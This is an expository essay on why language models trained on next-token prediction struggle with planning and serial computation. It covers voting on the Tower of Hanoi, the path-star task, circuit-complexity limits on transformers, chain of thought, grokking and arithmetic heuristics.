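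Others object to using the Tower of Hanoi as a test. They argue that nobody needs a language model to write out every move, since a short program can solve the puzzle, and that most real tasks tolerate a few errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accept both points but consider the puzzle a good test of reliability because one bad move ruins the solution. They used language models to solve it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

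The MAKER system made a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers for each move until one had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was much less accurate when its replies were long.

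If a single reply is right with probability p and competes with one wrong alternative, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 99.9%, a system without voting would have almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the risk of an error to about one in a billion per move, or about 0.1% for the whole puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and the final sequence of moves contained no errors.

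Voting works only if different samples rarely make the same mistake, so the independence that LeCun assumes makes the errors correctable here. The team ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. The errors were not fully independent, though, since one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. Step size also matters. Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on answers that each covered many steps, and Meyerson's formulas imply that the amount of voting needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

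MAKER shows that a model that is unreliable when generating token by token can be part of a reliable system. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and each move depended only on the current position and the previous move. Many tasks can't be divided so neatly, and voting won't help if most samples contain the same bad plan.

### A puzzle that ordinary training fails to teach

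Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that LeCun's argument assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor, whose small errors then accumulate. They give an example where training fails to do even that. It is a puzzle called the path-star task, in which several separate paths lead away from one starting point:

```
      3 → 9 → 4
    ↗
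  7
    ↘
      8 → 1 → 6
```

The prompt lists the links in random order, such as 9–4, 7–8, 1–6, 3–9, 8–1, 7–3, and then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 6. The answer is 7, 8, 1, 6. The numbers change from one example to the next, so the network has to learn a method. An easy method is to work backwards from the goal. Only 1 links to 6, and only 8 links to 1, so the first move must be to 8.

Teacher forcing splits the true answer into three separate predictions:

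| Answer so far | Number to predict | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | Trace the path back from the goal |
| 7, 8 | 1 | Find the link that starts with 8 |
| 7, 8, 1 | 6 | Find the link that starts with 1 |

In the last two rows, the input already contains the hard part of the answer, so the network needs only one lookup. It learns this shortcut quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's face. Once the network predicts 1 and 6 with probability close to one, training on those positions hardly changes its weights.

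The first move then has to be learned on its own, which is much harder. To get from 6 to 8, the network must do one lookup and feed the result into another, with more lookups for longer paths. If any lookup is wrong, the result is essentially random, so a network that has learned most of the method scores no better than one that has learned none of it. With ten candidate operations for each of ten lookups, there are ten billion combinations, and the loss doesn't fall as the network gets closer to the right one. Learning to predict 1 and 6 could have helped the network learn the lookups, because these numbers are the intermediate results of tracing the path back, but the network already predicts them using the shortcut.

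A network in this position can only guess the first move. It then follows its chosen path without a mistake, often to the wrong end. With d paths, it is right about one time in d. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 examples. One of the transformers, GPT-2 Large, had already been pre-trained on ordinary text. All three networks learned the training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they were right only about 49% of the time with two paths, 20% with five and 8% to 10% with ten. To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the networks a random first move, and the networks nearly always followed that path to its end.

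The error here occurs at the first move rather than building up along the path. Given the correct first move, a small transformer almost always completed paths of up to 40 numbers. Voting among samples wouldn't help, because they are evenly divided among the paths. A program that rejected wrong paths and tried again would soon solve this puzzle, but a task with many such choices could have far too many combinations to try.

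More examples wouldn't remove the shortcut, since it works on all of them. Yet the next-token loss does not favour guessing. With two paths, a network that guesses has a loss of 0.69 on the first move, while one that traces the path back has a loss near zero. A perfect predictor would solve the puzzle, but training doesn't produce one.

### Changing the order or hiding the answer

If the shortcut is to blame, removing it should help. One way is to have the network write the answer backwards, as 6, 1, 8, 7. Every number is then one lookup away from the previous one, and there is nothing to plan. Another is teacherless training, which replaces the earlier numbers of the answer with a meaningless token. The network has to predict the entire path from the prompt alone, so it can't use 8 to find 1. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

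| Paths | Numbers per path, including the start | Ordinary training | Reversed answers | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

The reversed answers show that the network can represent and learn the method, so the architecture is not the obstacle. Teacherless training is more interesting because the network worked backwards without being set up to do so. It learned the later numbers first, starting from the goal, and eventually reached the first move. Teacherless training often failed completely, though, because it gives the network no easy positions to start from. The small transformer learned only the easiest puzzle this way, and Mamba learned none.

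Reversal requires knowing which order makes the task easy, and ordinary prose may have no such order. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite work showing that models trained on reversed natural language predict it slightly worse. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) tested a form of masked language modelling, which doesn't restrict the network to one order. On a similar puzzle, this method reached 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for ordinary training. The paper's own version of reversed training reached only 49%, so the details of the reversal evidently matter.

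### Predicting further ahead

Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The network still learns to predict the next token, but extra outputs predict the one after that, and perhaps several more. After training, developers can discard these outputs and let the model write one token at a time as usual, or use them to draft several tokens at once and save time. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the large models trained with such a method.

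Multi-token prediction doesn't look far enough ahead for the path-star task. Mahajan's team found that it failed on puzzles with two paths, and that even with four additional outputs it couldn't solve the longer of the two versions they tried. Its record on ordinary tests is mixed. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), which established the method for large models, reports results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on natural language. On multiple-choice and similar tests, predicting two tokens at once made no difference, and predicting four made the model slightly worse.

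Mahajan's team therefore trained the network to predict a summary of everything that follows, a method called future summary prediction. In the simplest version, one additional output predicts which tokens will appear later, regardless of order. After "7" in the example, the main output has to predict 8 and the additional one has to predict that 1 and 6 will come later. Since 1 is only one lookup away from the goal, the network is again rewarded for the first step of tracing the path back. This version solved both path-star puzzles perfectly.

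Such a list is less useful when most of the later text is unrelated to the current part. To show this, the team adapted a task from *Roll the dice and look before you leap* (2025) by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues, in which the order of a text hides its structure. For example, a list might read "Rome, Milan, Naples, Italy", with the country always last. Naming the cities is easy for someone who has already chosen Italy. A next-token predictor gets the cities first, so it has to learn which ones belong together before it reaches the country that connects them, and this takes more training. When the text consisted of many unrelated lists, predicting every later token no longer sped up learning.

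The team's main method instead learns what to put in the summary. A second network trains on the same text from right to left, and the vector it computes from the later tokens becomes the target for the additional output. Because this second network has learned to predict the current token from what follows, its vector should emphasise the relevant parts of the future. This sped up learning on the lists however many there were. The team also pre-trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code:

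| Test | Next token | Multi-token | Future summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 53.1% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

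Training with future summaries scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average than next-token training. But training the second network roughly doubled the compute, and the team compared the methods at equal data, not equal compute. A next-token model trained with twice the compute might have closed some of the gap. With 3-billion-parameter models, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. The method makes most sense for a developer with plenty of compute but limited text. It also beat next-token training when the 8-billion-parameter model made 20 passes over only 50 billion tokens.

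Predicting several tokens at once can also cause errors, because the tokens may not fit together. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be "New York Knicks" or "Los Angeles Lakers". If separate outputs choose the city and the team at the same time, neither choice can depend on the other, so the result may be "New York Lakers". Systems that draft text this way usually have the model check the draft before accepting it.

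*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model writes in blocks. If the city is one block and the team is another, each has one bit of uncertainty, for a total of two. The whole answer has only one bit of uncertainty, because the city determines the team. The one-bit difference is the information left out when the blocks are treated separately. The paper proves that, for a model writing without access to the correct answer, this difference depends only on how strongly the blocks of the correct text depend on one another.

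Training can't change that number, because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. But such a model doesn't necessarily make a corresponding number of mistakes, because finished blocks become part of the context. A model that has written "New York" can use it when predicting the team. The practical danger is that a wrong early block causes errors in later ones, which is LeCun's problem with blocks instead of single tokens. Jiang's team therefore trained models to predict the same text both from the full context and with parts of the context hidden, so that they would rely less on any one earlier token. In fine-tuning experiments on five existing models, this gave the best average score on four of them and beat ordinary multi-token prediction by at most 2.46 points.

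### What the puzzle says about ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure affects stories. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex, and the reader later learns that Bob was a double agent who failed on purpose. A writer has to invent the secret before writing the betrayal. But a network in training is given the betrayal and the confession before it predicts how the plot is resolved, so it may learn to explain earlier twists without learning to plan them. It would then write arbitrary twists and invent explanations afterwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

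There are good reasons to expect this problem to be weaker in ordinary text. In the path-star task, all the difficulty lies in one position, and the numbers carry no other clues. Ordinary text is full of partial clues, and writers often state their plans, as in an outline or abstract. It also contains easy versions of hard problems. A network that had seen many paths requiring one lookup, then some requiring two, might learn to chain lookups without having to find the whole method at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that experience of this kind could help, although GPT-2 Large had evidently not gained enough of it from pre-training.

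Next-token training also teaches models something about tokens further ahead. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the observation that ordinary models already contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one, and uses that information to make them write several tokens at a time. But as Bachmann and Nagarajan note about earlier work of this kind, being able to predict a model's upcoming text from its internal state doesn't mean that the model has planned well, since the plan may be bad.

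The results from the 8-billion-parameter models are the most direct evidence of how large the problem is. Future summaries raised accuracy on the path-star task from roughly chance to 100%, but added less than three points on average on tests of science, mathematics and programming. If shortcuts did as much damage in ordinary pre-training as they do in the path-star task, we would expect a much larger gain on those tests. However, the tests mostly have short answers and may need little planning, which weakens the comparison. Writing a novel with a well-prepared twist would be a better test, but it is much harder to mark.

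## How much computation a model can do per token

A network that has learned the right method must still carry it out, and a transformer has to do so with the same fixed number of layers for every token. Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the third. A prompt lists swaps by position, such as 3 with 1, then 2 with 5, then 1 with 4, and asks where the ball ends up. The ball moves to position 1, stays there during the second swap, and then moves to position 4. Three swaps are easy to follow, but a prompt could list a thousand and require the model to give the answer as its next token.

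Suppose a ball is hidden under one of five cups, and a model must work out where it ends up from a list of a thousand swaps. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time, which takes a thousand steps that each depend on the last. A transformer processes all the tokens at once, but within a single pass each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. Making the network wider lets it do more work in each step but doesn't add steps. A wider network could in theory memorise the answer to every possible list, but five cups allow ten different swaps, so there are already 10³⁰ lists of 30 swaps.

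A faster method is for the network to combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps becomes 512 rearrangements, then 256, and after ten rounds just one, which gives the ball's final place. If each round takes two layers, an 80-layer network can do 40 rounds, enough for about a trillion swaps. With any fixed number of layers, the method fails once the list is long enough, but perhaps only on lists far longer than any prompt.

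### Circuits with a fixed depth

To find out whether a cleverer method could manage with the same number of rounds for every list, complexity theorists study circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an answer. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the answer, so it measures how many steps must follow one another. Three classes of problem matter here:

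- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if their gates can count. Each gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether at least, or at most, k of them are on. The number of gates can grow only as a fixed power of the input's length.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve if each gate has only two inputs but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The pairwise method puts the five cups in this class.
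- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length.

Each class contains the one before it, and most researchers believe that each is strictly larger.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that for a prompt of n tokens, each number inside the network has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, and that the small networks inside the layers need correspondingly little memory. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is enough bits to identify any position in the prompt but not to store the whole prompt. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable had assumed unlimited precision. With limited precision, a counting circuit of fixed depth can do all of one layer's arithmetic, including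 sums over all n positions. Stacking a fixed number of layers then gives a deeper circuit whose depth is still fixed.

Counting is enough to track the ball when there are few cups. With two cups, the ball has changed places if the number of swaps is odd, whatever their order. With three or four, a few stages of counting are enough. No such method is known for five. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If fixed-depth counting circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the class of problems they solve would be the same as NC¹.

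The assumption about precision isn't critical. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a proof by London and Kanade that networks fall into a smaller class, AC⁰, if their precision stays constant and they round after every operation. Circuits in AC⁰ use only AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that these circuits can't determine whether a long list contains an odd number of ones, so such a transformer can't track even two cups through a long series of moves that each either swap them or leave them alone.

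Real models also store numbers with a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. But all these theorems are about inputs that keep growing, and they rule out only a method that is always right. They are compatible with a network that handles every list that fits in its prompt.

### Whether the conjecture is still open

For networks with growing precision, the limit on the five cups depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release, and none of their titles mentions separating the two classes.

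In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a version of the P versus NP question for circuits that only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, because ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than these. For ordinary circuits, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) describes a problem with N input bits that needs at least about N(log N)^η gates for some positive η, which is barely more than N. Proving that counting circuits of fixed depth can't track five cups would require showing that they need more gates than any fixed power of N to do it. Another paper from that month, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), still calls this claim, written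 TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a standard conjecture.

Experts disagree about how soon such questions will be settled. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes that a proof of P ≠ NP now feels close. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on Computational Complexity, Fortnow in effect replies that no good approach exists and that a proof is unlikely in his lifetime. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the question about the five cups, because it concerns much larger complexity classes.

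The conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ could also be false. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that two n × n matrices could be multiplied in about n² steps, but in November OpenAI proved that the true exponent is 9/4. Even if TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, transformers might still fail to track the cups, because Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that transformers can't solve every problem in TC⁰.

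### Writing the steps down

The theorem about single passes does not apply to a model that reads its own output. If the model writes the ball's place after every swap, as "1, 1, 4" in the example, it can compute each new token from just the last place and the next swap. Each written token re-enters the network at the first layer, so the next pass can build on a finished result. A thousand swaps then take a thousand short computations in a row, and the number of layers no longer limits the number of computations.

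What a model writes before answering matters, as well as how much it writes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which models wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning it replaced, and did no better than when they answered immediately. The dots gave the network more positions to compute with, but they didn't carry results from one forward pass to the next.

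Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different numbers of written steps allow:

| Steps written for a prompt of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the cups |
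| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

For a thousand swaps, log n is only about ten. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few written steps would help. Their more general result, ignoring logarithmic factors, is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

CoT(t) is the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing t intermediate tokens, and TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in t steps. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. The left half of the formula means that a transformer can imitate each step of a Turing machine by writing one token. The right half limits how much the intermediate tokens can help. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a Turing machine can reproduce its computation in roughly (n + t)² steps, which is of the same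 order as t² + n².

To imitate the machine, the transformer has to reconstruct what is on the tape from the tokens it has written. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. Adding up the moves gives the current cell, and the network can then look for the last token that records a write to that cell. But attention computes averages rather than sums, so the same cell can give different values. If the machine is at cell 6 after 12 tokens, the average is 6/12, and if it is there again after 20 tokens, the average is 6/20. The network can also compute 1/12 and 1/20, which gives the pairs (6/12, 1/12) and (6/20, 1/20). Both pairs point in the same direction as (6, 1), so rescaling them to the same length makes them identical, and attention can match them. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the layer-norm hash, after layer normalization, the rescaling operation that transformers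 already contain.

Their construction requires small changes to the standard design, including a more flexible form of that rescaling and an idealised kind of attention that gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest. The ceilings in the table hold with or without those changes.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* reaches a similar conclusion using circuits. If a circuit with T gates solves a problem, a transformer can solve it in T tokens by writing the value of one gate at a time. This works even at constant precision, with vectors whose length grows only as log n, where n is the input length. Constant-precision transformers provably can't solve some of these problems in a single pass, so in that case the benefit of writing out intermediate steps doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

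Even so, a method that needs n³ steps would require the model to write a billion tokens for a prompt of a thousand, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. A transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes, but real models have finite context windows.

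### What a network can compute and what it learns

A theorem that some transformer can solve a problem proves only that suitable weights exist. Training may never find them, as happened with GPT-2 Large on the path-star puzzle. An impossibility result holds regardless of training, because there are no suitable weights to find.

The cup task shows how easily people confuse the two. The experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* included composing permutations of five items, a slightly more general form of that task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. The theorem doesn't specify the length at which a particular network must fail, and the pairwise method needs only five rounds for 32 permutations. If a network with a dozen layers fails at that length, the likelier explanation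 is that training didn't find the method, though the failure looks like an example of the theorem's limit.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* likewise says that, for its own task, the theoretical bound does not establish what causes errors on finite inputs. It also cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, in which trained transformers learned shortcuts that worked at the lengths seen in training but failed on longer inputs. Such failures can occur even with two cups, a case that can be solved by counting.

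Written steps also help a network learn. A network trained only on the ball's final place gets no credit for tracking it correctly through most of the list. If the text also gives the place after each swap, the network has a separate, easy prediction to learn for every swap. But pre-training provides these intermediate places only where people wrote their steps down, so much of the learning is left to reinforcement learning.

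### Problems that stay serial

Tracking the five cups is unusually easy to parallelize, since doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. Other problems may not allow this saving. Suppose a prompt contains thousands of rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true", along with a few starting facts, and asks whether they lead to a contradiction. Each conclusion may be needed to trigger the next rule, and the problem is as hard as any in P. If the usual conjectures hold, no method can solve all such cases in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log n. An 80-layer network that answers immediately could then run out of layers on a prompt of ordinary length.

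*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) builds on this by proposing that some important tasks need more sequential steps, which extra parallel computation, such as a wider network, can't replace. The paper acknowledges gaps in this argument. The assumption that some problems in P resist parallel computation is unproved, and it concerns the hardest cases, so typical ones might still allow a parallel solution. For the very hardest problems, the total amount of computation may matter more than its order. Nobody has yet measured how serial real tasks are, and the paper suggests doing so by testing them with different mixtures of serial and parallel computation.

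A model can do more serial computation per token if it has more layers or runs the same layers repeatedly. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs one block of layers several times before producing a token. Running a 20-layer block five times takes about as much arithmetic as running 100 separate layers, but needs a fifth of the weights. A developer can also raise the number of loops for harder problems without making the network larger.

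A looped network can need fewer rounds than a chain of thought because it updates every position at once instead of adding one token at a time. It could use the pairwise method to track 1,024 swaps in about ten rounds, instead of writing 1,024 places. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do with the same number of iterations, and another that they can do strictly more when that number grows only as log n. These proofs, again, are about what a network could do with suitable weights. Ordinary text contains examples of written reasoning but doesn't show what a network should compute in each loop, so training has to discover the intermediate results from the final answer.

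Carrying information from token to token does not guarantee more serial power. Mamba and similar state-space models do this, yet their standard forms also fall within TC⁰, because their updates are simple enough to compute in parallel. A network with more complicated updates can exceed this limit, but it has to process a training text step by step. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes such training as close to the worst case for current hardware, because the processors spend much of their time waiting for memory and little can be done to shorten the run on a long sequence.

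Merrill and Sabharwal suspect a general tradeoff between parallelism and computational power. A network that trains efficiently on thousands of processors has to do most of its work in parallel, so any architecture suited to very large training runs may have a limit like the transformer's. They also mention that the restriction might be useful if it steers networks towards things that are easier to learn, but they have no evidence for this.

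Chain of thought partly avoids the tradeoff. Teacher forcing keeps training on written steps parallel, so the work becomes serial only when the model writes its own steps. The limit in principle therefore applies to a network of fixed depth that must answer in one pass, and for five cups at growing precision it still depends on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. A larger network can postpone the failure but not remove it. Letting the same network write its steps removes that particular bound, but each token it writes requires another pass through every layer.

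## Whether models learn rules or collections of shortcuts

A network may have enough layers to carry out a method, or enough room to write out its steps, and still not learn it. A high test score doesn't prove that the network has learned the method, because there are other ways to score well.

A model has learned a rule if it follows one procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input. Long multiplication is a rule, but a lookup table isn't, because it covers only the questions stored in it. A model can also combine many shortcuts, or heuristics, that each narrow down the answer. For 47 × 38, multiplying the last digits shows that the answer ends in 6, and rounding both numbers up puts it below 2,000. A few more hints could be enough to pick out 1,786.

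Accuracy on familiar inputs can't tell these apart. If the training and test questions all use numbers of up to three digits, a large table with good shortcuts for the gaps might score 98%, and so might a model that does long multiplication and occasionally slips. Three other tests are more informative:

- Longer inputs. A table has no entries for six-digit numbers, and shortcuts that suit three digits usually fail on them, but long multiplication still works.
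- A new question about the same system. A model that predicts a planet's path from gravity has most of what it needs to state the force on the planet. A model that merely continues curves may not.
- Inspection. Researchers can look for the procedure inside the network, then disable parts of it to see whether the answers depend on them.

Each test can mislead. For example, a model that has learned long multiplication may still fail on long numbers because it has too few layers to finish the calculation.

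### A network that learned to add

The clearest case of a learned rule comes from very small networks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information that 5 comes before 6. Trained on half the table, the network got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the rest for the first 100,000. Its accuracy on the rest then rose to nearly 100% by about a million steps. They called this late generalisation grokking.

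Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. On this clock 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than a full turn. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 2πka/113 for a and 2πkb/113 for b, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
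2. It adds the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is right and lower if c is wrong.
4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the results to get a score for each answer.

One value of k would not be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With k = 1, the right answer, 37, would score 1, and the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. The network used five values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

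Nanda's team tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The network was therefore using this method, and the rest of its output slightly hurt its performance.

The sudden jump in test accuracy came from gradual changes in the network. In the first 1,400 passes over the data, the network memorised its training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it slowly built the trigonometric method, which the team tracked by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies kept. Test accuracy stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered on new pairs. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so it favours the trigonometric method, which needs smaller weights than the memorised table. Once the method was in place, weight decay removed the table and test accuracy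 jumped.

### What changes the outcome

In these experiments, longer training led to generalisation only in combination with other factors. Nanda's networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). With enough data, they generalised without a delay. Power's million-step example had no weight decay, but it trained on small random batches, and the team found that the noise from this also helps. In another of their tasks, using 1% less data lengthened training by 40% to 50%. On the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks only memorised, even with 95% of the table, though the team stopped after 100,000 steps.

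In grokking, a model generalizes long after it has fit its training data, but this delay is not itself a sign of rule learning. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay in models trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in models trained on arithmetic.

Larger networks don't necessarily find the rule more directly. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division. The smallest learned neither the training examples nor the rule in the time allowed. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set, and the largest memorised first and generalised later. Song and Ye's explanation is that extra parameters speed up both memorising and generalising, but memorising more, so models beyond a certain size usually memorise first.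 With the largest division tables they tried, no model size showed the delay between memorising and generalising in all ten runs.

Researchers can't test these networks on longer inputs, because addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs. The networks learn a rule that works for all of them, but they can't apply it to addition modulo 127.

Inspection is also better at confirming a rule than at ruling one out. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a rule in networks that had seemed to multiply modulo a prime using a messy mixture of all frequencies. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and 2 is 3² while 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the messy mixture became a clean version of the clock method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular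 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the clock method in a quite different kind of network, one that generates images of numbers.

### Looking for grokking in pre-training

Pre-training differs greatly from these experiments because a language model usually gets each text about once, along with trillions of tokens on other subjects. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss had settled at a low value, and measured generalisation by benchmark scores after light fine-tuning. Well after the loss on a group of texts had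 settled, scores on related questions rose, with a longer delay for harder material.

This is weak evidence that the model was learning rules. Li's team grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, and this sorting partly produces the sharp rise within each group. A better score also doesn't show how the model gets its answers. However, the team did find that the model increasingly processed related texts through the same parts of the network, as one would expect if it were replacing separate memories with something shared.

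*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token fell in one sharp drop, much as in Michaud's theory that many sudden steps add up to a smooth curve. Sudden learning is therefore common in ordinary pre-training, but a drop could come from learning a rule, a fact or a stock phrase.

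Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes that scale would produce much better generalisation if developers trained extremely large networks on small, varied datasets, with very large changes to the weights at each step. The networks would memorise little and do badly until late in training, then reach a general solution as the grokking networks do. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right, but suggests testing it on arithmetic with models of several trillion parameters.

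### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a useful test because everyone knows the rule. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplications, it became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it long after its accuracy had levelled off, in the hope of grokking, did not help. Right answers were more likely when parts of the calculation had appeared in the training data, which suggests that the model was matching pieces of familiar problems.

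The scores are out of date, and GPT-3 is small by current standards. The failed attempt at grokking is still informative, although the researchers may have stopped training too early. Power's experiments show how much the training time needed for grokking can vary between tasks.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examines several models and traces most of their accuracy on short arithmetic problems to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. For 47 + 38, one neuron might respond to sums between 80 and 90 and another to sums that end in 5. Neither pattern identifies the answer alone, but only 85 fits both. The paper calls this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both had this kind of mechanism, so a nearly ninefold increase in parameters had not replaced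 it with an algorithm. In a model whose intermediate versions are public, these heuristics were the main source of accuracy from early in training.

Like a bag of heuristics, the clock method adds up votes. Each of its five frequencies gives high scores to several wrong answers, and only the right answer scores high on all five. But a single formula produces all these votes and covers every pair, whereas a bag of heuristics may have gaps. Real models may contain some of each. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) examined mid-sized language models and found numbers arranged partly in circles, along with signs of the clock method.

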